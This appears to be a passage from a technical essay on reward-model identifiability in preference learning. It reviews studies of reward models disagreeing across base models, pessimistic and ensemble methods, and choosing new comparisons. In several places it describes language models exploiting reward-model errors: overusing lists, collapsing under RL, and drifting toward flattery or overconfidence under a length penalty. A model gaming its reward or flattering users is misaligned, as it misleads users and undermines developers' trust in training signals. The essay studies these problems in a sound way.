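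A more general result doesn't depend on the penalties. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses the order of their qualities while preserving every rating, so no method that uses ratings alone can be sure of ranking them correctly. Outside information, such as whether a note cites sources, can help. Having experts grade notes would also settle the neutral point, but at the experts' own viewpoint.

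## Evidence from reward models trained on the same preference data

If comparisons determine only part of a reward and the model's initialization determines the rest, two reward models trained on the same comparisons from different initializations should agree on new pairs from the same source but may disagree on other responses. Researchers have looked for this pattern in real reward models by varying either the random seed or the pretrained network that training starts from.

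### Agreement on familiar data, disagreement elsewhere

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each copy was trained on. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, using the same training data but different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

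The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. At the largest size, they predicted 69.2% of choices between chatbot replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and 71.4% of choices between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks.

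Different picks may matter little if the top few responses are nearly tied, so the scores the models gave one another's picks are more informative. Models with a different pretraining seed scored a chosen response well below the score from the model that picked it, and below the scores from models that shared that model's pretraining seed. Larger models showed this difference too. As reinforcement learning trained a language model against one of the reward models, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

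This is good evidence that the preference data don't determine rewards for unfamiliar responses. It is weaker evidence about null directions, because a new pretraining seed changes the features φ as well as the starting θ, so a null direction in one network may not correspond to one in another.

Agreement between reward models doesn't show that the data determine a reward. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the language model's responses were lists when it was trained with any of three of the five reward models tested, or with the average of all five. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Reward models with the same architecture and similar pretraining text can extrapolate in the same mistaken way, so their disagreement shows only part of what the data leave undetermined.

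### Ten last layers on the same features

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) came closer to the linear case. They partly trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, froze everything except the last layer, and trained ten last layers in parallel on about 50,000 pairs. Each layer has 2,048 weights and receives the same φ, so the ten models differ only in θ.

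They then scored the preferred responses in four benchmark datasets. The median variance across the ten rewards was above 3 in each dataset, or a standard deviation of at least 1.7. A different constant added to each model's rewards could produce this spread. The researchers therefore also computed the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, which cancels any constant, and found that it varied substantially too.

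However, some of the variation may come from scale, which doesn't affect how a model ranks responses. The study reports variances rather than how often two layers favour different responses, so we can't tell how much of the variation would change which response is chosen.

Null directions probably don't explain the result, because 50,000 pairs are more than enough to determine 2,048 weights unless the pairs are extremely repetitive. Short training seems a more likely explanation. The ten layers were trained on half of the data once, over about 2,060 steps of AdamW, with a step size that started at 10⁻⁵ and decayed. Adam changes each weight by roughly the step size each time, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. Standard software initializes a layer of this width with random weights of about that size. If Banerjee and colleagues used such a default, much of the disagreement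 could come from the random initial weights.

### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the starting network matters. It builds on a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers that introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt. The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". Among ten leading reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

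In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested this pattern with word lists that psychologists had validated. One list contains words for agency (the pursuit of individual goals), such as "success" and "skills", and words for communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". The researchers used ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, to score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

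When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that ranked certain words highly regardless of the prompt would not produce this reversal.

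A second list, of 2,040 words for five moral values, gave less clear results. Words for care showed the expected reversal. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family of models ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. For these three values, the models may differ in which words they generally rank higher rather than in their values.

On average, both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models, which had 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

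This comparison has confounders. The ten models came from several developers with different data and methods, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore turned to the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first list, and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared even in the versions trained only to predict text, so preference training can't be its only source.

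They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. As in direct preference optimisation, log(q/p) is, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn a model with token probabilities p into one with probabilities q. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

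For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This result comes from a single prompt, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one particular model.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

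To control for data and method, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. They used low-rank adaptation, which updates a network through small added matrices, and made two passes through about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved each model and used it to score its whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

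The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stayed roughly constant without closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

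The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the pairs made little difference, but larger datasets reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. Every run made two passes through its data, so larger datasets also meant more training, from about 1,600 steps for the smallest to about 13,000 for the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more training.

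A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based model did. Its gap to the other two models remained at the largest data size, 106,000 pairs, and seemed to widen slightly during training on the Skywork pairs.

Two more reward models, built on Gemma and Llama by other researchers, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method kept the base model's word-prediction layer and penalised changes that would harm its text generation. This penalty pulls the network towards its starting point, so it could preserve a gap even in directions that the comparisons determine. Christian and colleagues say that separating the penalty's effect from the base model's would take more targeted experiments.

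They also cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which tracked how language models trade off values during training on human feedback. The study found the same pattern, in which large initial gaps between base models narrowed but did not close.

One-word answers are unlike most responses that a reward model scores. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but the evidence for longer text is preliminary. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, and each plotted point represents one trained model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

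### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting an unwanted preference from a reward model's score can create a different problem. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

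| Average result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score answers with less hedging as more confident. Trivia accuracy may also have fallen simply because shorter answers left out the required fact. The rise in confidence supports their explanation more directly, but it is small.

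The penalty didn't change how the reward model weighs other features, so the side effects must come from the language model's behaviour. In a linear version of their theory with normally distributed features, reducing the reward weight on feature i by g changes the average of feature j by

−g · Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. The covariance is measured over that model's own responses, not over the preference dataset. If accurate answers tend to be long, penalising length makes answers less accurate.

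Flattery and length can be linked in the same way. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the person's side were on average about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the researchers found no significant change in flattery in their training experiment.

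They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the original language model. Depending on that model, the correction can succeed, succeed with side effects, strengthen another bias, or remove something useful. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes.

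In one of their re-tests, a published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The pooled figure can mislead because it depends partly on differences in reward between prompts, which don't affect which answer to a given prompt is best.

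Retraining the reward model could shift a bias in another way. In the running example, setting the agreement weight to zero gave politeness the whole value of 1. The length-penalty experiment doesn't test this because nobody refitted the reward model. It shows that correcting a reward can be risky, but not that the preference data left the reward undetermined.

### Why a gap might narrow without closing

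The differences between base models are consistent with the theory that comparisons don't determine the reward in some directions, so the starting point does. But two other explanations predict much the same results. Training may be too short to overwrite the starting point in directions that the comparisons do determine, or the comparisons may determine a direction so imprecisely that models with different features fit the noise differently.

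The running example shows how hard it can be to distinguish an open direction from slow learning. Suppose one reward model starts at (0, 0, 1), which rewards agreement, and another starts at (1, 0, 0), which rewards accuracy. For each model, take the reward for an accurate, blunt disagreement minus the reward for an inaccurate, blunt agreement. The table shows the gap between the two models' reward differences under gradient descent with squared loss, exact labels and very small steps. In the last column, the dataset also includes the third kind of pair described earlier, which differs by (0, 1, 0.9).

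| Training time | Gap with the original two kinds of pair | Gap with the third kind added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The part of the gap along the null direction never closes with the original pairs, and closes very slowly when the third kind of pair is added. At time 10, the two cases look the same, because in both the gap has narrowed sharply and seems to have stopped narrowing.

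The plateau that Christian and colleagues observed could therefore have either cause, and we can't tell which from the number of parameters. The last layers of their Gemma and Llama models have about 2,300 and 3,100 features, so even 13,000 varied pairs could determine all their weights. But the added matrices contain millions of adjustable parameters, so by the local gradient test, training the whole network must leave many null directions. Some of these may affect how the model scores "Love" and "Freedom", while others may not affect the score of any response.

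The smaller gap with larger datasets is also ambiguous. New pairs can remove null directions, so the gap may shrink as the dataset grows if it comes from directions the data leaves open. Slow learning would produce the same result here, because the larger datasets came with more training steps. Slow learning doesn't easily explain why the Qwen-based model's gap seemed to widen, but one run on one prompt is weak evidence.

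The base model could also affect the learned reward through the norm rather than the starting point. Separately pretrained networks scale and arrange their features differently, so training could produce different rewards even when it starts at zero, just as changing the scale for agreement changed the reward in the running example.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement between reward models lies outside the row space. A direct test could use one base model with frozen features, as in the study of ten last layers, but only 1,000 pairs. With 2,048 features, there would be at least 1,048 null directions. A known reward could replace the raters and supply exact choice rates, which would remove noise and allow the learned rewards to be compared with the correct one.

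The researchers would compute the singular value decomposition of D and start several last layers from points that differ by a known amount along a null direction, a direction with a small singular value, or a direction with a large one. They would then train with plain gradient descent until the loss stopped falling. If the theory is right, differences along null directions will stay exactly the same, while the others will disappear at rates that depend on their singular values.

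Replacing the exact choice rates with a few simulated labels per pair would show the effect of weak identification. Models with different starting points would still converge to the same value in a weakly determined direction, but that value would change each time the raters relabelled the pairs. More labels would reduce this variation but would not change the gap between models along a null direction.

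The researchers could measure the effect of the features by repeating the test on two base models with every last layer starting at zero. Any gap that remained after full training on exact choice rates could not come from noise or from different starting weights in the last layer.

Applying this to reward models whose features change during training is harder. Christian and colleagues have released their training code and saved models, so others could extend their experiment by training on datasets of different sizes for the same number of steps, then continuing each run much longer. They could also compute, for many pairs of words, how much of the gradient of the reward difference lies outside the span of the gradients for the training pairs. If open directions cause the lasting gap between Llama and Gemma, the gap should be largest for the word pairs with the most gradient outside that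 span, and longer training shouldn't close it.

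## Acting cautiously and collecting the missing comparisons

When a decision depends on something the existing comparisons don't determine, a developer can look for a response that does reasonably well under every reward consistent with them, or collect the missing comparisons. The cautious approach needs no new labels, but it requires choosing a baseline, and a different baseline can reverse which response it favors. In the running example, about 100 labels for the missing comparisons largely remove the need for the cautious approach.

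### Choosing by the worst case

A pessimistic system rates each policy by its lowest value across all the rewards that fit the data, then uses the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose again that the norm of θ is at most 3, so t lies between −1 and 2. The language model has four equally accurate ways to answer the user who has the business plan. The table shows each reply's reward minus the reward of a blunt disagreement.

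| Reply | Reward | Lowest possible | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite disagreement | t | −1 | 1.2 |
| Polite agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt agreement | 1 − t | −1 | −0.2 |
| Blunt disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pessimistic system agrees politely, because the comparisons fix that reply's reward at 1. This is 0.2 less than the reward for polite disagreement, the best reply, but it avoids a worse mistake. A system whose reward model happened to learn t = −1 would choose blunt agreement, with a predicted reward of 2 and a true reward of −0.2.

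The third column is the lower end of the earlier worst-case interval, which is the minimum-norm estimate minus a deduction proportional to the length of the null part. For polite disagreement, this is 0.5 − 1.5. Polite agreement has no null part here, so its deduction is zero.

### A case where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues show that caution can also matter when the data technically determine everything relevant. They compare a cautious policy with the greedy policy, which always chooses the response with the highest reward under the maximum-likelihood estimate. Their counterexample has four responses and true parameters (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

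| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The n − 1 comparisons give a precise estimate of the second weight, but the estimate of the first weight, which matters far more, depends on a single label.

Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, a Bradley–Terry rater prefers a₂ about 27% of the time. If the single label ranks a₂ above a₃, the estimated first weight is positive. Then a₁ scores above a₄ and a₂ scores above a₃, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Its expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27, however large n is. The theorem states a weaker bound of 0.1.

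This is an extreme case of weak identification. The greedy policy fails along a direction that isn't null, and it would recover if the number of labels on the second pair also grew. Along a null direction, more labels on the same pairs don't help. In the running example, a training run that started at (0, 0, 3) ended at (2, −1, 2), and adding such labels would leave it choosing blunt agreement.

The pessimistic version considers every θ close enough to the maximum-likelihood estimate, measured by the semi-norm from earlier plus a small multiple λ of ordinary length. The lowest value of a policy over this set is

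estimated value − (error bound) × ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is a baseline feature vector. The last factor measures coverage. It is large when few comparisons vary in the direction of φ̄ − v.

With v = (0, 0, 0), the coverage factor in the counterexample is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁ and a₂. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the deduction for a₄ disappears as data accumulate, while the deductions for a₁ and a₂ stay large. The pessimistic policy's loss therefore also falls in proportion to 1/√n.

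In general, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times √(d/n) times the coverage factor of the best policy, ignoring a term for the confidence level. The coverage condition requires this factor to stay bounded. They also prove that, for problems with a given amount of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee also holds relative to any other policy, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. In the running example, the data cover polite agreement but not polite disagreement. More labels of the existing kinds don't shrink the deduction for polite disagreement, so the loss of 0.2 remains no matter how many are collected.

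The result is for linear rewards. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, as in a full neural network, the paper's error bound includes a part that more data don't reduce, and the paper leaves open how to remove it.

### The choice of baseline

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so a worst-case value has to be measured relative to a reference point. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but none about the first. The data therefore appear not to cover (1, 1) at all when it is measured from zero, but they cover it well when it is measured from (1, 0), because the two responses differ only in the second feature.

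Changing v can change the decision because it alters which reward is the worst case for each policy, even though every individual reward still ranks the policies the same way. The next table gives the lowest possible advantage of each reply over each of four baselines, with t still between −1 and 2.

| Baseline | Polite disagreement | Polite agreement | Blunt agreement | Blunt disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
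| Blunt disagreement | −1 | **1** | −1 | 0 |
| Blunt agreement | −3 | −1 | **0** | −2 |
| Polite agreement | −2 | **0** | −2 | −1 |
| Polite disagreement | **0** | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Bold marks the pessimistic choice in each row. For three of the four baselines, that choice is the baseline itself. A pessimistic system leaves its baseline only when some other reply is better under every reward that fits the data. A developer whose current model flatters users could therefore use that model as the baseline, keep the flattery, and call the result cautious.

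Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, so that more responses count as covered. This rule would fail in their own counterexample, where the most common response, a₂, appears in every comparison. With a₂ as the baseline, the data cover a₁ well, but the values of a₃ and a₄ both depend on the single label. One label isn't enough to rule out either sign for the first weight, so the pessimistic policy would choose a₁ or a₂ whichever way that label came out. It would lose at least 1 every time, while the greedy policy makes this mistake only 27% of the time. Their theorem still holds because the coverage factor of the best response is now about √n, which makes the bound very weak.

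It seems safer to choose a baseline whose quality someone has checked by other means, such as answers written by experts. How often a response appears in the data is weak evidence of how good it is.

Manski's work on decisions with partial identification uses minimax regret, a criterion that needs no baseline. The regret of a reply is how much better the best available reply would have been under the same reward. Over all values of t, the largest possible regret is 1 for polite agreement, 2 for blunt disagreement, and 3 for each of the other two replies. Polite agreement is therefore the minimax-regret choice, because its largest possible regret is the smallest.

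Minimax regret depends instead on which replies are available. If the only options are polite disagreement and blunt agreement, either could be worse than the other by 3. Tossing a coin to choose between them minimizes the largest expected regret, reducing it to 1.5. When caution leads to a coin toss, collecting labels is probably the better use of a developer's effort.

### Ensembles as an approximation

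When the reward is a large neural network, nobody can list every reward that fits the comparisons. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores with a cautious rule. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited earlier for evidence that reward models disagree, tried the average, the median, the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation.

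Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, and they worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when the members differed only in later training. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards is the closest counterpart to pessimism, but it did worse than the other rules for combining them.

Errors remained when all the members shared them. Summarisation models became too brief when trained for factual consistency and too wordy when trained for general quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats, including the lists described earlier.

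The running example suggests a reason to expect such gaps. If every member's last layer starts at zero, gradient descent takes each one to (2, 0.5, 0.5), and the ensemble shows no disagreement about politeness and agreement. If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the contrast between the two has a standard deviation of only about 0.014 across members, although the data allow any contrast from −3 to 3. In this case the disagreement reflects the spread of the starting weights, which can be much narrower than the range the comparisons leave open.

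Ensembles also have the baseline problem, because each member's rewards for a prompt can include a different constant. These constants can change which reply wins under the minimum rule, just as adding 3 to one person's rewards did in the earlier two-person example.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add the small penalty described earlier, which applies to the sum of the two rewards in each pair and gives all the members the same zero point for each prompt.

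They also point out that worst-case methods like Zhu and colleagues' account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample of comparisons. These methods take the features as given, so if pretraining produced features that can't express what raters care about, the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards they cover.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It draws many responses to a prompt, 64 in the main experiments, and selects the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

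(average reward of the selected responses − average reward of reference responses) + β × (loss on the comparisons).

The first term lowers the score of whatever the reward model currently ranks highest. The second keeps the model consistent with the human choices. Their theorem shows that performance is close to that of any best-of-several policy the data cover, which is the same kind of guarantee as before.

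PET was tested on summarizing Reddit posts, with language and reward models of 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person. The usual precaution in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Reward model | With the usual penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
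| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training against the ordinary reward collapses, while training against the pessimistic one works. This is good evidence that PET removes errors that reinforcement learning would otherwise exploit. The practical gain is small, however, since the best result with PET is only 0.6 percentage points above the standard method's, a difference that could easily be noise.

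The gain was larger when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a classifier supplying both the preference labels and the final score. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the standard method and 95.0% for direct preference optimisation.

The successful model in the summary experiment had moved about twelve times as far from the original model as the standard method's model had, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Distance from the original model is therefore a crude guide to where a reward is unreliable, because a response can be unusual in ways that raters have compared many times.

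PET depends on its reference responses much as the pessimistic policy depends on v. Suppose the running example has unlimited labels and a reference that always disagrees bluntly. Any t between 0 and 1 then minimizes the best reply's advantage over the reference, and polite agreement has the highest reward throughout that range. If the reference always agrees bluntly, the advantage is smallest when t is 0 or less, so PET would learn an agreement weight of at least 1, although the true weight is −0.2. Xu and colleagues use a model trained to imitate human-written summaries as the reference, which seems reasonable for that task. For personal advice, a developer would first have to check whether the reference flatters people.

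### Which pairs would settle the question

A new comparison helps identify c·θ only if its feature difference has a part outside the current row space. With several new comparisons, c·θ is identified when the null part of c is a weighted sum of the null parts of their feature differences.

The running example has one null direction, so a single new kind of pair is enough. Any pair works if its two responses differ by unequal amounts in politeness and in agreement, but some pairs need far more labels than others. The table shows how many labels are needed to estimate the contrast between politeness and agreement with a standard error of 0.25, assuming that earlier labels have determined the accuracy weight and the sum of the politeness and agreement weights.

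| New pair | δ | Raters choosing the first | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate blunt agreement, inaccurate polite disagreement | (1, −1, 1) | 65% | 70 |
| Polite disagreement, blunt agreement | (0, 1, −1) | 80% | 100 |
| Agreement, disagreement, both blunt | (0, 0, 1) | 45% | 260 |
| Polite, blunt, both disagreeing | (0, 1, 0) | 77% | 360 |
| Accurate polite disagreement, inaccurate blunt agreement | (1, 1, −1) | 97% | 510 |
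| The earlier third kind of pair | (0, 1, 0.9) | 74% | 33,000 |

Pairs that vary one attribute at a time are the easiest to interpret, but they are not the most efficient. Changing politeness and agreement in opposite directions doubles the signal, so it takes about a quarter as many labels if raters are equally divided. The most efficient pair in the table also sets accuracy against politeness, which divides raters more evenly. But that pair relies more on the assumption that the value of accuracy adds to the values of the other attributes, so the direct comparison is probably worth the extra 30 labels.

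With enough labels, the direct comparison also leads to the same choice under all four baselines. With 100 labels and an estimate equal to the true contrast of 1.4, a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. Polite disagreement is then clearly better than blunt agreement, so a pessimistic system no longer chooses blunt agreement when that is the baseline. It would still choose polite agreement under three of the four baselines, because polite disagreement is only 0.2 better than polite agreement. After about 150 labels, it chooses polite disagreement under all four.

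Zhu and colleagues note that their theory suggests next comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. This rule would find the missing contrast here. However, it uses only the features, so it gives the pairs in the first and fifth rows of the table the same priority, although one needs seven times as many labels as the other. To tell them apart, a developer needs a rough idea of the true reward, which a small pilot study could provide.

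### Choosing pairs with the final policy in mind

A last layer with thousands of features may have too many poorly covered directions to investigate individually. Han and colleagues choose comparisons by how much they would improve the final language model. Because human labels cost more than generated responses, they propose generating many candidates for each prompt and paying raters to compare only the most informative pairs.

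Larger pools of answers make rare pairs easier to find. Suppose the model disagrees politely in 5% of its answers and agrees bluntly in another 5%. Two random answers to a prompt include one of each only 0.5% of the time, while eight include at least one of each about 10% of the time.

Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation and judges the trained model by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. As described earlier, the gradients of all the available pairs span an identifiable tangent space. A design D specifies how often to sample each pair, and the matrix Σ_D is the resulting average of ggᵀ, where g is a pair's gradient. A second matrix, I, measures how much the trained model's own answers vary in each direction. Under their assumptions, with enough data, the loss from imperfect training is at most a constant times

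(1/n) · tr(I Σ_D⁺),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any way of learning from the labels, on average over a prior on θ. The loss falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of Zhu and colleagues, because the penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. A small error e then costs only about e². A greedy policy can jump to a much worse response after an equally small error.

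To see what the criterion recommends, suppose the model gives the four replies about the business plan equally often. A share q of the labels goes to pairs that differ by (0, 1, 1), and the rest to pairs that differ by (0, 1, −1). Leaving accuracy aside, the criterion equals

1/(8q) + 1/(8(1 − q)).

It is smallest, at 0.5, when the labels are split evenly, and it rises to 12.6 if 99% of them go to the first kind. If the model instead follows the old pattern, with 90% of its replies being polite agreement or blunt disagreement, the best design still assigns a quarter of the labels to the other contrast.

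Careless use of the formula would lead to ignoring that contrast. At q = 1, the pseudoinverse assigns zero to the missing direction, so the criterion falls to 0.125, which makes the design look four times better than the best legitimate one. The variance formula had the same flaw. Han and colleagues exclude such designs by assuming that D covers the whole identifiable tangent space. In their experiments, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. With a multiple of 0.001, the criterion at q = 1 is about 250 instead of 0.125.

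Both matrices depend on the unknown true parameters, so the practical version uses the reference model's parameters instead. In simulations with a known reward, this version did almost as well as a design that used the true parameters. Choosing pairs according to how likely the reference model was to produce them did poorly, and in one of the two simulations it hardly improved with more labels. Developers who compare the responses their model produces most often may have the same problem.

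Han and colleagues then tried the method on real language models.

| | Film reviews (IMDb) | Anthropic's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2-large | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters |
| Candidates | 1,000 prompts with 2 responses each, or 175 prompts with 8 each | 160,800 existing pairs |
| Pairs used for training | 175 | 80,400 or 96,480 |
| Alternative method | First 175 pairs, or first 2 responses to each prompt | First pairs in the dataset |
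| Measure of success | Sentiment score at a given distance from the reference model | GPT-4.1's preference over the dataset's preferred response |

The chosen pairs gave better results than the alternative in both film-review tasks, with 30 and 80 independent repetitions. They also did better on Anthropic's comparisons, at both budgets and all three settings for the randomness of the answers. Each of those win rates comes from 500 test prompts, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

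These experiments support choosing pairs carefully, but they don't test whether doing so can recover an undetermined contrast. Every pair from Anthropic's data already had a label, so the method could change the mix of comparisons but not add a new kind. Taking the first pairs in a file is also a weak baseline, because if the file groups similar conversations together, the first half may leave out whole topics that a random half would include.

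The researchers also reduced the network's features to the 128 combinations that varied most before choosing among Anthropic's pairs, and this could matter more for identification. If polite replies nearly always agree, the difference between politeness and agreement varies little, so this step might discard the contrast that a developer needs to study.

### Changing the environment

When the data are behaviour over time, observing the agent in a new environment plays the same role as collecting a new comparison. The result from Cao and colleagues discussed earlier shows how a second discount rate can reveal what the first left open. Amin and Singh, in the 2016 paper that proposed the standard form with rewards from 0 to 1, let an experimenter choose the environments and observe an agent that acts optimally in each. If the experimenter can set any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments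 is enough to determine everything about the reward except its zero point and scale, which behaviour cannot reveal.

A simple version shows why so few experiments are enough. The experimenter assigns the worst outcome a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. A third outcome has a reward of 0.3, which the experimenter doesn't know. The agent first chooses between the third outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. It gambles, so the unknown reward must be below 0.5. The experimenter then lowers the chance of the best outcome to 25%. The agent takes the certain outcome, so the reward must be above 0.25. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine the reward to within about 0.001.

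An experimenter can usually choose from only a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh show that repeatedly picking the most informative remaining environment is then within logarithmic factors of the best possible plan. The method also requires an agent that maximises expected reward. People often don't do this when choosing between gambles, so a developer who used such choices with human raters would need a more realistic model of how they treat risk.

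In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward selects examples from which a learner can infer it. In the earlier example of an assistant that solves a user's problem, a teacher could use the environment where attempts always fail. Only an assistant with the shaped reward keeps attempting there, so seeing the assistant wait rules out that reward. More generally, the teacher looks for the smallest set of environments in which every wrong reward leads to a visible mistake in at least one of them. A developer who doesn't yet know the reward can't select environments this way, but the size of the teacher's set shows how few environments could be enough.

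### Assuming a cause instead

Some developers try to separate attributes without collecting new labels, by assuming which ones cause people's preferences. Causal reward modelling divides the features of a response into those that influence the rater's judgement and those that only correlate with them, then trains the reward not to depend on the second group.

In the running example, the choice between polite disagreement and blunt agreement depends on the causal assumption. If we assume that agreement has no effect of its own, then t = 1 and polite disagreement ranks higher. If we assume instead that politeness has no effect, then t = 0 and blunt agreement ranks higher.

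Another method rewrites a response to agree with the user, changing nothing else, then trains the reward model to score the original and the rewrite equally. This adds a row (0, 0, 1) to D with an invented reward difference of 0. Like the invented ties in PRO, it makes t formally identified. If raters valued agreement at 0.9 and politeness at 0.1, the original comparisons would look the same, but the method would score polite disagreement 1 above blunt agreement. Polite disagreement should score 0.8 below.

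Such assumptions can be sensible. Few people would object to a reward that ignores irrelevant spelling variants, and collecting labels to test that assumption would probably be a waste. Flattery is harder, because some people may value agreement. Rewriting the responses is still useful there if the developer sends both versions to raters. With about 260 labels, the developer could then measure the effect that the causal method assumes to be zero.

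### Attributes nobody has named

A new pair separates politeness from agreement only if its writer knows to vary the two independently and keep everything else fixed. Suppose polite disagreements tend to give reasons, blunt agreements don't, and nobody has listed giving reasons as an attribute. If raters value reasons at 0.4, the new pairs will show a reward difference of 1.8 instead of 1.4, and the developer would conclude that θ is (2, 1.4, −0.4). More labels would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

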